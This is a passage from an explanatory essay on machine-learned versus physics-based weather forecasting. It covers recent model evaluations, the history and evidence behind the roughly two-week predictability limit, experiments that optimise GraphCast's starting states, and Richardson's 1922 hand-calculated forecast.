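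Forecast centres now run such models every day. ECMWF (2025) launched AIFS ENS, with 51 members, on 1 July 2025 and reported that it outperformed physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%. When ECMWF checked its learned and physics-based ensembles against weather station readings, which neither model had produced, the learned ensemble was better for temperature near the ground at all lead times and for rainfall in the first half of the forecast, while the physics-based one was better for wind near the ground (ECMWF, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*). ECMWF upgraded both kinds of model on 12 May 2026. The new single-forecast version of the AIFS outperformed the new physics-based model on ocean waves at medium range and on snow cover.

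Physics-based forecasts are also improving. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that an upgrade in November 2024 improved the scores of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts outside the tropics by several percent. This was the largest gain from a single upgrade since 2011 for the ensemble's upper-air forecasts.

The clearest practical success is in forecasting hurricane tracks. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported in September that Google DeepMind's model had the most accurate track forecasts of the 2026 season so far in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, ahead of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the second year running. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model's forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

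Some headline scores overstate how well learned models forecast. Early comparisons were uneven because they started the learned models from ERA5 but the physics-based ones from the centres' daily analyses. Many also judged the forecasts against ERA5, on which the networks had trained. Messori and colleagues cite a study over California in which learned models did no better than global physics-based ones against station measurements of wind, and clearly worse than a detailed regional model. Smoothing also raises the learned models' scores. They do at least as well as physics-based models on moisture transport, point by point, but the atmospheric rivers in their forecasts, narrow bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to coasts, tend to be too small and too weak. These problems reduce the learned models' lead but do not remove it, since AIFS ENS is ahead for temperature against station readings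 and the hurricane tracks are judged against the storms' actual paths.

### Fitting a rule instead of finding a match

A forecaster who searches for analogues uses only the few past states closest to the present one, whereas a forecaster who fits a rule uses the whole record and can apply the rule to states unlike any in it.

The one-scale ring model shows how much less data it can take to learn the rule than to wait for a past state to recur. Each variable's rate of change depends only on that variable, the next one and the two before it. Suppose a forecaster does not know the equation, but guesses that the rate is a quadratic formula in those four variables, the same all round the ring. Such a formula has 15 coefficients: one constant, four for the variables, and ten for their squares and products. In a ring of 40 variables, one exact state and its rates of change give 40 equations for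 these 15 unknowns, which is enough to find the rule. With a force of 10, this ring has a dimension of about 29.5, so by the recurrence formula it would take about 3 × 10²⁹ states to find a match to within 10%.

Good guesses about the form of the rule account for the whole difference. This does not contradict Cecconi and colleagues, who limited their argument to methods that make no guess about the dynamics, but that limit does little to defend the broader claim that data cannot replace laws.

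A neural network assumes less about the form of the rule than a 15-coefficient formula does, so it needs many more examples. Its main assumption is smoothness, meaning that a small change in the state produces a small change in the forecast. Smoothness alone is not enough, because the number of examples needed to pin down an arbitrary smooth function also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Short steps help, because most of the atmosphere changes modestly and in fairly simple ways in six hours, and the network has to learn only that change. It also helps if each place depends mainly on its surroundings and the same physics applies everywhere.

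Hassanzadeh and colleagues give a similar explanation for why van den Dool's estimate of 10³⁰ years does not apply to the networks. The estimate assumes a search for the nearest past state, while a network learns a smooth map from one state to the next over a short step. They also question the estimate's assumptions about the attractor dimension, and suggest that training data without the smallest and fastest motions are easier to forecast from. Nobody has yet derived how many years of data a network needs, which they call an important open problem.

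### Sixty-four small networks

The clearest demonstration that local rules avoid the recurrence problem uses the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of wrinkling flame fronts. In *Model-Free Prediction of Large Spatiotemporally Chaotic Systems from Data*, Pathak, Hunt and colleagues (2018) simulated a front 200 units long, whose attractor had a dimension of about 43. They recorded the front's height at 512 points and trained networks to forecast it from the recording alone.

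The forecasts came from a reservoir computer, a network that takes little computation to train. Its 5,000 nodes have fixed random connections. At each step, every node combines signals from a few other nodes with the new input, so the nodes' values depend in a complicated way on recent inputs. Training uses linear regression to adjust only the weights that turn those values into an output. To forecast, the network takes each output as its next input.

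One reservoir could forecast a front 22 units long, but longer fronts needed reservoirs too large to be practical. Pathak and colleagues therefore divided the 200-unit front among 64 reservoirs. Each one forecast 8 neighbouring points, using those points and the 6 on each side as input. After every step, neighbouring reservoirs exchanged their results, so a disturbance could still travel along the whole front.

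The forecasts stayed accurate for about eight Lyapunov times. A Lyapunov time is the time in which a small error grows by a factor of e, so over eight of them it grows about 3,000-fold. Forecasting as far by analogues would require a past state that matches the present one to within a three-thousandth of the tolerated error. Even with a tolerance as large as the attractor, the recurrence formula gives about 10¹⁴⁹ states, whereas Pathak and colleagues used 70,000 for training. The formula is unreliable for totals, but a correction of the size found for the ring model would still leave the number far above 70,000.

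Knowing the law would have helped surprisingly little. When Pathak and colleagues solved the true equation from the same slightly wrong starting point, the forecast lasted only a little longer. They then lengthened the front and added reservoirs in proportion:

| Length of front | Attractor dimension | Number of reservoirs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 43 | 64 |
| 400 | 85 | 128 |
| 800 | 167 | 256 |
| 1,600 | 338 | 512 |

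The forecasts were about equally good at all four lengths, with the same number of training steps. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Reservoir Computing* (2026) later reran the 64-reservoir scheme and got accurate forecasts for about seven Lyapunov times, so the result does not depend on one group's settings.

The dimension per unit of length explains why the record did not have to grow. Twenty points cover about 8 units of the front, which account for fewer than 2 of its 43 dimensions. Short stretches of the front often come close to repeating, though the whole front never does. Each stretch depends on its surroundings, so "fewer than 2" understates what each reservoir has to learn, but the difficulty depends on the stretch and not on the length of the front.

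When the equation was the same at every point, Pathak and colleagues could train one reservoir on one stretch and copy it 64 times without losing accuracy. When they added a small term that varied along the front, about 3% as large as the typical rate of change, the copies failed, but separately trained reservoirs still worked. A network trained on one place can therefore be used at another only if the same rule holds in both, or if the network has information about how the places differ.

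The experiment used complete, noise-free data and an equation with no cascade of ever smaller and faster motions. It shows that a high dimension does not by itself prevent forecasting from data, but it cannot show how far ahead the weather can be forecast.

### Locality in the atmosphere

The same reasoning applies approximately to the atmosphere. A jet stream of 50 metres per second carries air about 1,000 km in six hours, so the weather at one place six hours from now depends mainly on the present weather within about that distance. The Earth's surface has the area of about 150 circles of that radius, so each global map contains roughly 150 separate examples of how weather develops. If patterns become independent after two days, 40 years of maps hold about 7,300 independent states but more than a million regional examples. The useful number is smaller, because examples from the Sahara help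 little in forecasting the Arctic.

Van den Dool had already used this with his 900 km circles, but weather moving in from outside them limited how far ahead he could forecast. A learned model removes that limit by stepping all regions forward together and updating each region's surroundings before the next step, much as neighbouring reservoirs exchange their results.

Unlike the reservoirs, most learned weather models have no fixed boundaries between regions. Researchers can measure how far a model's dependence reaches by calculating how much each input value affects a chosen output. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this for GraphCast's forecast of rain around Dubai six hours ahead. Nearby values mattered most, but values from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific also had some influence, although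 weather cannot travel that far in six hours. The pattern of distant influence followed the mesh of points that GraphCast uses to pass information around the globe. GraphCast therefore learned to depend mostly, but not entirely, on nearby values.

### Dubai, April 2024

Sun and colleagues studied a storm that the region's training data should not have prepared any network to forecast. On 16 April 2024 the United Arab Emirates had its heaviest rain on record. In *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report 144 mm at Dubai Airport, a year and a half's worth, and 259.5 mm in 24 hours at the wettest station. In ERA5, which averages over larger areas, the 12-hour peak around Dubai was 60 mm, while the highest value there in the period covering the training data was 33 mm.

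Five days ahead, GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm, at nearly the right time and place. Eight days ahead, it still forecast about 41 mm. FuXi, a Chinese learned model, got the timing and circulation right but forecast less than 33 mm five days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm fairly well, so GraphCast's forecast was notable mainly because its training data included no such rain in that region.

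Sun and colleagues considered whether GraphCast had extrapolated from weaker storms around Dubai or applied what it had learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which they call translocation. They found no sign of extrapolation. The storm came from an ordinary type of mid-latitude low-pressure system, and the training data contained many such systems between 20 and 50 degrees north with as much rain or more. The flow of moisture from the south was unprecedented for Dubai but not for the hemisphere.

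A stronger test would be to retrain GraphCast without those storms, but this was too expensive. Sun and colleagues instead cited the network's worldwide reach, which is weak evidence because it shows which present conditions affect a forecast for Dubai, not which past storms shaped the network. GraphCast's design supports translocation more directly. It applies the same learned functions at every point of its mesh, so training on a storm over Florida adjusts the same parameters that later forecast rain over Arabia. Its inputs also include latitude and terrain height, the kind of information that the copied reservoirs lacked.

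Several of the same researchers had earlier run the full test on a smaller scale, using tropical cyclones and a network called FourCastNet. Trained without any cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the network could not forecast category 5 storms. When the researchers removed the strong cyclones from only the Atlantic or only the Pacific, it could still forecast category 5 storms in that ocean. The network therefore needed strong cyclones in its training data, but they could come from a different ocean.

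GraphCast did poorly on the hemisphere's heaviest rainstorms, such as one over Florida in December 2023 that reached 90 mm in 12 hours. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 papers on extreme weather and concluded that physics-based models keep an advantage for record-breaking events, because learned models forecast records too seldom and too weakly. Two studies from October 2026 question whether this holds for learned ensembles. *Beyond the record* challenges the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes, and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* reports an advantage for learned ensembles on record-breaking heat. The results probably differ partly because earlier studies mostly tested single forecasts. Training on squared error pulls these towards the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the most extreme ones.

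### The theory inside the training data

Defenders of physical laws reply that the networks did not learn from data alone. ERA5 comes from a physics-based model, which supplies most of the values where observations are few. Beucler and colleagues add that learned models usually start from an initial state prepared by a physics-based system, and that some forecasts for several weeks ahead also use physics-based forecasts as input. They argue that if physics-based modelling got worse, so would the learned models' data, starting points and benchmarks. Developers sometimes also add physics by hand. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that limiting outputs to physically possible values, such as non-negative rainfall, substantially improved rain forecasts.

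Every weather network has learned from data that depended on decades of theory, which scientists used to decide what to measure, convert satellite signals into temperatures and fill the gaps between instruments. This is a sufficient answer to Anderson's claim that enough data makes theory unnecessary.

The use of reanalysis data is a weak defence of the recurrence argument. Hosni and Vulpiani had already assumed complete states and exact measurements, and reanalysis supplies roughly that, with less accuracy. The physics in reanalysis improves each state but adds no states to the record, so it cannot explain why 40 years of data were enough to train a model.

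A reanalysis follows its forecast model for 12 hours at a time, so the networks probably learned in part to imitate that model, especially where observations are sparse. To that extent, their forecasts still rely on physical laws, only computed faster. But ERA5 uses ECMWF's 2016 forecasting system, and AIFS ENS beats the much-improved 2025 version at predicting station temperatures, which a pure copy of the 2016 system should not do. The extra skill may come from the observations, which correct the reanalysis in every 12-hour window and so record where the model went wrong. ECMWF also trained the AIFS further on its more recent analyses, so ERA5 is not the only source of its skill.

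Forecasting without any reanalysis would test the reply more directly. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes bringing such a system, AI-DOP, into real time. It forecasts directly from observations, with no analysis of the atmosphere. ECMWF says its forecasts can capture significant weather events, which is a lower standard than matching the best models across hundreds of targets. Beucler and colleagues caution that even these systems use observational products with physical modelling built in. This modelling helps turn an instrument's signal into a usable measurement, but it contains no rule for stepping the weather forward, so the network has to learn one from the observations.

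## Whether weather forecasts must end at about two weeks

Learned models can now usefully forecast individual days about as far ahead as the best physics-based models, which is around ten days. Meteorologists have long held that no method will take such forecasts much past two weeks, an estimate that is older than most of the evidence for it. If they are right, better measurements and models can add only a few more days.

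### Where the two-week figure came from

In 1966 a panel led by the American meteorologist Jule Charney reported on whether a worldwide programme of weather observation was feasible. The programme's value depended partly on how fast errors grow, so the panel compared twin experiments from the three most realistic global models of the day. It judged five days a reasonable estimate of how long an error took to double. According to *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, the panel put the limit of forecasting at about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer.

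The 1966 experiments did not agree closely. In one set of runs, all predictability in the Northern Hemisphere vanished after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the shape of the starting error. In Joseph Smagorinsky's model, very small errors grew slowly for a month because the simulated weather was nearly periodic, then doubled every six or seven days. The two-week figure came from the model Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa built in Los Angeles. *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024) notes that people have usually credited it to Lorenz's 1969 work instead.

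An error that doubles every five days grows sevenfold in 14 days, so the horizon formula gives two weeks only if the starting error is about a seventh of the tolerated one. Each halving of the starting error would add five days. Two weeks was therefore a forecast horizon for starting errors of a particular size, not a predictability limit that holds however small the error is. The models of 1966 could hardly have shown such a limit, because their coarse grids left out the small, fast motions that cause it.

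Other estimates from the period were longer. Lorenz suggested perhaps three weeks, but warned that he could not rigorously defend his assumptions. Smagorinsky concluded in 1969 that the limit for large weather systems was at least three weeks. In UCAR's *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR*, a modeller recalls plotting the errors from an early twin experiment and showing the plots to Charney. The error levelled off after three to four weeks, and the modellers cautiously told colleagues that they had found a theoretical limit.

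Estimates of the doubling time then fell, and by 1975 Lorenz had reported that large models generally gave two to four days. If errors double every two and a half days, a starting error one-seventh of the tolerance grows to the full tolerance in only a week. People still use two weeks as a round number, but the evidence for it now comes from a different kind of experiment.

### Shrinking the starting error in realistic models

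Researchers look for a predictability limit by repeatedly reducing the starting error in a realistic model and measuring how much forecast time each reduction adds. Zhang, Sun and colleagues did this with ECMWF's 9 km model in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). They ran sets of ten 20-day forecasts, starting on three dates in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one version, the ten starting states differed by as much as ECMWF's uncertainty about the initial state. In the other, the differences were a tenth as large. They used the same model in every run, so all the spread came from the starting states.

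With realistic starting errors, the forecasts for the middle latitudes took 10 to 12 days to become as different from one another as the weather on unrelated days. With errors a tenth as large, they took 14 to 15 days. The anomaly correlation fell to 0.6 after about 10 days with realistic errors and after 13 to 15 days with the smaller ones.

Forecasts for 8 January 2016 show how completely a forecast can fail after 15 days. Much of northern Europe was more than 5 degrees colder than normal that day, and the control forecast from 15 days earlier missed the cold. Another run, whose starting state differed from the control's by only a tenth of today's uncertainty about the starting state, predicted slightly mild weather for northern Europe. It also predicted extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures were normal or slightly warm.

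Zhang and colleagues fitted the growth of error with an equation adapted from one that Lorenz proposed in 1982:

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the squared error as a share of its saturation level, and a is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems. The constant b is the rate at which small motions, such as thunderstorms, add error to the large ones. The factor (1 − ε) stops the growth at saturation. Solving the equation gives the time in which the squared error grows from ε₀ to a tolerance E:

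T = [1/(a + b)] × ln{ (aE + b)(1 − ε₀) / [(aε₀ + b)(1 − E)] }

If b is zero, T grows without limit as ε₀ shrinks, as in the horizon formula. If b is positive, T stays finite even when ε₀ is zero, because the small motions still create an error.

For example, a = 0.4 and b = 0.0012 per day roughly reproduce the results above if the squared starting error of today's forecasts is 1% of saturation. An anomaly correlation of 0.6 corresponds to E = 0.4. The table compares a system with these values to one with the same a but no error from small motions.

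| Starting error compared with today's | Horizon with b = 0.0012 | Horizon with b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 9.8 days | 10.5 days |
| A tenth | 13.4 days | 22.0 days |
| A hundredth | 13.5 days | 33.5 days |
| None | 13.5 days | No limit |

With b = 0.0012, cutting the starting error tenfold extends the forecast by three and a half days, and removing it entirely adds only two more hours. Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their own fits, writing that further reductions might add only hours or even minutes. Most of the possible gain comes from the first reductions. They estimated that cutting today's starting error by 20% could add a day, and halving it could add two.

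Small features became unpredictable much sooner. Even with the reduced starting errors, forecasts of features less than 200 km across lost all skill within three days, those under 400 km within five days, and those under 1,000 km within ten. The 9 km model has to approximate thunderstorms, so Zhang and colleagues also ran an American model with a 3 km grid, which simulates the larger ones directly. They could manage only one pair of ten-day runs, but errors grew at much the same rate as in the ECMWF model.

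Other models give similar limits. UCAR's *Confronting the unpredictable* describes an experiment that Falko Judt published in 2018. Judt ran a global model for 20 days from the observed weather of a day in late October, treated that run as the truth, and compared it with a nearly identical run. All predictability was gone after about 17 days. According to Vonich and Hakim's summary of this experiment, one by Tobias Selz in 2019 and a second by Judt in 2020, errors levelled off at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

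Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), ran the physics-based model ICON with starting errors reduced in ten steps from today's size to a thousandth of it. They ran it for 45 days at each size, on grids of 20, 40 and 80 km. Down to about a tenth of today's error, each reduction by the same factor extended the forecast by the same amount, as the horizon formula predicts. Below that the gains shrank, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. This is shorter than Judt's 17 days partly because Selz and Craig counted a forecast as over when the squared difference in wind reached a quarter of saturation (an anomaly correlation of about 0.75), whereas Judt waited until no predictability was left.

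Ensembles can stay useful for longer. Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher estimated in 2015 that ensemble forecasts have some skill for up to about 23 days, according to Vonich and Hakim. Averaging the runs leaves mainly the large, slow patterns, which are the most predictable part of the weather. An ensemble with skill at day 23 may therefore show that a region is likely to be wetter than normal, but it cannot show which day a storm will arrive.

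Twin experiments compare a model only with itself, so they underestimate the limit if simulated thunderstorms disturb the large-scale winds more than real ones do. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the experiments more likely overestimate the limit, because finer models contain more small instabilities, which make errors grow faster. Several independently built models give a limit between 12 and 20 days for the middle latitudes. This is reasonable evidence that the limit exists, but weaker evidence for any particular number, because the number depends on the error tolerated, the region and the size of the weather feature.

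### Choosing the starting state after the fact

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit against real weather instead of a second model run. They used a version of GraphCast with a grid spacing of one degree, or about 110 km. Instead of adjusting the network's parameters, as training does, they adjusted the starting weather, as follows:

1. Start GraphCast from the ERA5 state for a date in 2020 and forecast two days ahead.
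2. Compare each six-hour step with what ERA5 shows really happened, and combine the squared errors over the whole globe into one total.
3. Work backwards through the steps to find how a small change in each number of the starting state would change this total.
4. Shift every number slightly in the direction that reduces the total, and repeat from the first step, up to 100 times.
5. Lengthen the forecast by three days and continue from the improved starting state.

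Gradually lengthening the forecast makes the search easier, because the error of a long forecast depends on the starting state in a very complicated way. The procedure resembles 4D-Var, but ECMWF uses 4D-Var to fit only 12 hours of observations that have already arrived, whereas Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting state to the same weeks they were forecasting.

They did this for 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020, with windows of up to 14 days. At ten days the squared error was on average 86% lower than in forecasts from the unadjusted ERA5 states, and at least 77% lower in every case. The average reduction is equivalent to a root-mean-square error about 63% lower. For every sixth day of the year, they extended the window to 32 days and used more precise arithmetic. Forecasts from these starting states had about the same error at 15 days as ordinary GraphCast forecasts had at five.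 The anomaly correlation for the height of a mid-level pressure surface stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, twice the limit found in most twin experiments.

The extra precision was needed because longer windows require finer and finer adjustments to the starting state. GraphCast is also chaotic, and in their own twin experiment small errors grew exponentially after an initial dip.

Vonich and Hakim ruled out several simple explanations. The adjusted forecasts were not just smoother, since most variables kept about as much day-to-day variation as in ERA5. In twelve cases, the gains were equal or slightly larger when the forecasts started from a different reanalysis and were checked against it. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in an initial state. On average, they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Other research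 suggests that this circulation is too weak in ERA5. However, applying only the average adjustment reduced the error by just 1 to 2%, so nearly all of the gain came from adjustments specific to each date.

### What the adjusted forecasts show

Vonich and Hakim found hundreds of starting states that gave skilful forecasts beyond two weeks. They argued that no such states should exist if errors from small motions spoiled the large-scale weather within that time, so they suggested that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large scales.

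The weakness in this argument is that the procedure uses the weather it is meant to predict. Suppose a cluster of thunderstorms over Kansas may or may not form on day 3, nothing measurable on day 0 shows which, and the two outcomes bring different weather to Europe by day 20. GraphCast's grid is too coarse to represent thunderstorms. But GraphCast is chaotic, so some small change to the starting winds will probably steer it towards either kind of European weather. Anyone who already knows Europe's weather on day 20 can search for the change that produces it. The adjusted forecast will then be right at day 20, although nobody could have predicted that weather on day 0.

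Vonich and Hakim give two reasons why the fit is unlikely to be arbitrary. For a 32-day forecast, the starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the weather it has to match, so it cannot simply store the answer. They also found that ten times as many repetitions hardly reduced the error further. But the starting state still has 10.8 million adjustable numbers, and the target numbers are not independent, because the weather at one place and hour largely determines the weather nearby and six hours later.

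Running the same states in another model is a better test, because a more accurate picture of the atmosphere should improve any good model's forecast. Vonich and Hakim ran all 732 adjusted states in Pangu-Weather. At day 4 the states reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, its largest gain at any lead time. Some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two moments in GraphCast's starting state and has no input for vertical wind, so some of the improvement was bound to be lost. Even so, much of the adjustment probably corrected GraphCast's own faults rather than errors in ERA5.

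A follow-up study from November 2026, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, strengthens this suspicion. Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the ERA5 starting states unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. They used low-rank adaptation, a technique from language models that changes a large table of parameters using two much smaller ones. Adjusting only 1,536 numbers reduced the ten-day error by 71%. Adjusting about 90,000, or 0.25% of GraphCast's parameters, reduced it by 86%, about as much as adjusting the starting state had for the same dates.

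Adjusting only the model therefore improves the forecast as much as adjusting only the starting state. Adjusting both did little better, however the changes were balanced between them. So a large gain from adjusting the starting state does not show that the starting state caused the error.

Vonich and Hakim then used a second model, Pangu-Weather, to check the changes. At each step, they calculated a change to the starting state and a change to GraphCast. They kept the change to the starting state only if both models' forecasts of the mid-level pressure surface improved over ten days. If only GraphCast's forecast improved, they kept the change to GraphCast instead. In the first round, which fitted five days, 17% of the proposed changes improved both models' forecasts, and 45% improved only GraphCast's.

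| Adjusted starting state used alone | Error reduction in GraphCast | Error reduction in Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Without the referee | 79% | 14% |
| With the referee | 31% | 21% |

With the referee, the gap between the models shrank from 64 percentage points to 10. GraphCast still reached 75% when it used both the new starting states and the changes to its parameters, so most of its gain had moved from the starting state into the model. With the original ERA5 state, the parameter changes improved the forecast by 7% on the first day but worsened it by 9% on day 5, so they probably fitted one particular stretch of weather rather than correcting a general fault.

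The 21% is the more credible measure of how much a better starting state would help. At the growth rates in the twin experiments, reducing the error by a fifth would add roughly one day to the forecast. Even this figure depends on knowing the next ten days, and the two models may share faults because both trained on ERA5. Vonich and Hakim also fitted a separate correction to GraphCast for each forecast day, which did better than any single adjustment but made it easier to fit chance features of one particular sequence. They now say they are less certain that following the weather for 30 days is evidence of a longer predictability limit.

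### Whether learned models contain the butterfly effect

A learned model can reveal a limit caused by small, fast errors only if such errors grow in it. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) ran the learned model Pangu-Weather from very slightly different starting states. The differences grew slowly, with no sign of the butterfly effect.

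Their 2026 study repeated the test on six learned models. All runs began on 26 June 2021, a day with strong thunderstorms over North America, from states that differed by a thousandth of today's uncertainty. For comparison they ran ICON on a 2.5 km grid, fine enough to simulate large thunderstorms directly. In ICON, the energy of the differences between runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly at small scales and where rain was falling.

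In Pangu-Weather and in Aurora, a much larger model from Microsoft, the differences between forecasts grew slowly from the start and formed the same patterns as today's far larger forecast errors. Each reduction in the starting error extended the forecast by the same amount, down to the smallest error tested. Taken literally, these models imply that weather has no predictability limit.

GraphCast seemed to give the opposite result. Its small differences grew quickly at first, and its predictability limit levelled off at about 15 days, close to the traditional two weeks. But the differences appeared as noise spread evenly over the map, with no connection to rain. Selz and Craig traced the noise to graphics processors, where learned models usually run in low-precision arithmetic. The rounding errors there can be larger than the tiny differences under test. On an ordinary processor, GraphCast's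 noise was about five times weaker and its limit moved to about 17 days, so rounding had produced a false limit. For two other models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the fast growth disappeared.

NeuralGCM solves the equations for large-scale winds and uses a neural network only for what the grid misses, but it still lacked the rapid growth of small differences. GenCast, which produces much sharper weather maps than most learned models, also lacked it, apart from weak signs that Selz and Craig attributed to noise. A model's design and size seem to matter little. Selz and Craig blamed the training data because the analyses contain errors about a thousand times larger than the differences under test. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also blame the training data, but for lacking small and fast motions.

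In September 2026 Chen and colleagues examined four machine-learned ensemble models, including ECMWF's AIFS ENS. In waves about 4,000 km long, the spread between forecasts grew realistically. At 400 km, NeuralGCM's ensemble version began with less than a tenth of the spread in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Its spread should have risen quickly to the same level but did not. The other three models began with about the full spread for that scale, so the comparison could not show whether tiny errors would have grown quickly in them. The result therefore supports Selz and Craig mainly because of NeuralGCM's behavior.

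This matters little for everyday forecasts, because today's starting errors are so large that they grow directly in the big weather systems, where learned models behave realistically. But it weakens the case for month-long predictability. Adjusting GraphCast's starting conditions may produce accurate 30-day forecasts partly because the model lacks the errors from thunderstorms that would otherwise spoil them. Vonich and Hakim suggested instead that the lack of this error growth might be realistic, if thunderstorms affect the large-scale flow less than physics-based models imply. Selz and Craig trust the physics-based models more. Their position is better supported for now, because several of those models give similar results and the errors in them grow through a known physical process.

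### Averages over weeks

Forecasts for three to six weeks ahead, which meteorologists call subseasonal, do not contradict a two-week limit if they give averages. They usually indicate whether a whole week is likely to be warmer, colder, wetter or drier than normal. Some conditions that affect these averages, such as the temperature of the tropical oceans and the moisture in the soil, change slowly.

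Averaging can reveal a signal too weak to help much with single days. Suppose a warm ocean shifts a region's temperature up or down by typically 1 degree for a month, and a forecaster knows this shift exactly. Unpredictable weather adds variations of typically 4 degrees, which become independent after two days. A forecast of the shift then has a correlation of only 0.24 with the temperature on a single day. Its correlation is 0.42 with a weekly average and 0.68 with a four-week average, because the random variations partly cancel. The forecasts for individual days are no better, but the forecast for the month passes the usual threshold of 0.6.

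Lorenz accepted that some features of the weather, such as El Niño, are predictable more than a month ahead. He also pointed out that a forecaster can rule out most weather situations because they do not occur at the time of year being forecast. The modeller who remembered showing Charney the early error curves thought detailed forecasts past two or three weeks were probably impossible, but considered ensembles useful for forecasting weeks to months ahead.

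A claim of skill at six weeks is therefore hard to judge without knowing the averaging period and the baseline the forecast was compared with. Beating the seasonal average may require little more than knowing the state of the tropical Pacific. The adjusted GraphCast forecasts do conflict with the traditional limit, because their 27.5 days refers to the weather at particular moments rather than to averages.

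### The 129-day estimate

The longest recent estimate of the limit is 129 days, give or take seven, from Wei Zhang of the University of Miami and Zoltan Toth, formerly of the US weather agency NOAA. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* explains their reasoning. If nothing entered or left the atmosphere, its fixed rules would preserve all information about its starting state, and a forecaster who knew that state perfectly could forecast for ever. But the atmosphere absorbs sunlight, and the phases of the individual photons are random and unknowable. This adds a tiny uncertainty, first at the smallest scales and eventually at all of them. Zhang and Toth argue that predictability ends completely once incoming energy has replaced all the energy in the atmosphere, and they calculated how long that takes from measurements of the energy and its flow.

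Only part of this range would be useful. Toth and Zhang add two 57-day periods to today's 14 days, but they expect forecasts as good as today's to be possible only until about day 71, the end of the first added period. In the second, skill would be weaker than any seen in current forecasts.

Toth is right that nobody can observe how the tiniest errors in the real atmosphere grow, so every estimate based on them rests on assumptions. But the replacement of energy is a poor measure of how long information lasts. A misplaced thunderstorm contains a very small share of the atmosphere's energy, and in ICON differences much smaller than that grew 100,000-fold within half a day. In Valadão and colleagues' simple model of turbulence, even random molecular motion was enough to start the growth. Photon noise could also start it, long before sunlight had replaced much of the energy. The 129 days may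 be a valid upper bound, but that is no reason to think forecasts can get near it. Toth acknowledged that the limit "has a theoretical feel to it".

### What would settle the dispute

The most useful test would apply Vonich and Hakim's procedure to weather with a known predictability limit. Selz and Craig ran ICON for 45 days on a 20 km grid, and its limit, by their threshold, is 12 to 13 days. Vonich and Hakim have so far fitted GraphCast only to reanalyses. If they could also fit it to ICON's simulated weather for four weeks, the fit to real weather would not be evidence about the atmosphere's limit. If the fit to ICON failed after about two weeks while the fit to real weather still lasted four, that would be strong evidence that the real atmosphere is more predictable than ICON. Differences between ICON's climate and GraphCast's training data would complicate the comparison, so the test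 would need short forecasts as a check.

Vonich and Hakim have proposed running a physics-based model from the adjusted starting states as another test. They also want to compare the states with observations that weren't used in the adjustment. If the adjusted states agree with those observations better than the original ones do, that would suggest they are more accurate and don't merely compensate for GraphCast's faults. Practical forecasting would also require finding such states using only data available before the forecast starts, and nobody has yet shown how to do that.

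The case for a limit also needs better experiments. Selz and Craig lacked the computing power to run the 2.5 km version of ICON long enough to measure its limit, and Zhang and colleagues had enough for only ten days with their 3 km model. Month-long runs at these resolutions, from many dates and with several sizes of starting error, would show whether the limit stays near two weeks when models simulate thunderstorms directly.

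Everyday forecast scores will not settle the question soon. In the ICON model, the gains from better starting states shrink only once the error in those states is below about a tenth of today's. Until then, both sides expect forecasts to improve steadily.

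## Whether more observations improve weather forecasts

In twin experiments, a more accurate starting state extends today's forecasts by several days before any limit takes effect. Forecast centres improve that state by collecting more observations and using them better. Hosni and Vulpiani doubt that more data always helps, and weather forecasting is their main example. Their recurrence argument was about records of the past, but this one is about observations fed into a model based on known laws. They write that early attempts at numerical forecasting failed "precisely because they took into account too much data", and that beyond a certain point more data makes forecasts worse. Their evidence is a forecast that Lewis Fry Richardson published in 1922.

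### Richardson's forecast

Richardson calculated the forecast by hand while driving ambulances in France during the First World War. University of Washington lecture slides put the calculation at 1,000 hours. He used observations from 20 May 1910 to work out how fast the surface pressure at a point in Bavaria was changing, then assumed it would keep changing at that rate for six hours. This gave a rise of 145 hectopascals (hPa), but the actual pressure was nearly steady, according to American Scientist. For comparison, meteorologists call a storm explosive if its central pressure falls by about 24 hPa in a day.

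Surface pressure is the weight of the air overhead, so it changes only when the amounts of air flowing into and out of the column differ. The Austrian meteorologist Max Margules showed in 1904 that forecasters could not calculate this change directly from measured winds, because they would need to know the winds with impractical precision. Peter Lynch retells the argument in *Margules's tendency equation and Richardson's forecast* (2003). If air enters one side of a box 200 km wide, about the spacing of Richardson's grid, and leaves the other side 1.3 metres per second more slowly at every height, the pressure rises by 140 hPa in six hours. To get the change right to within 1 hPa, a forecaster would need to know the difference between the two winds to within a centimetre per second.

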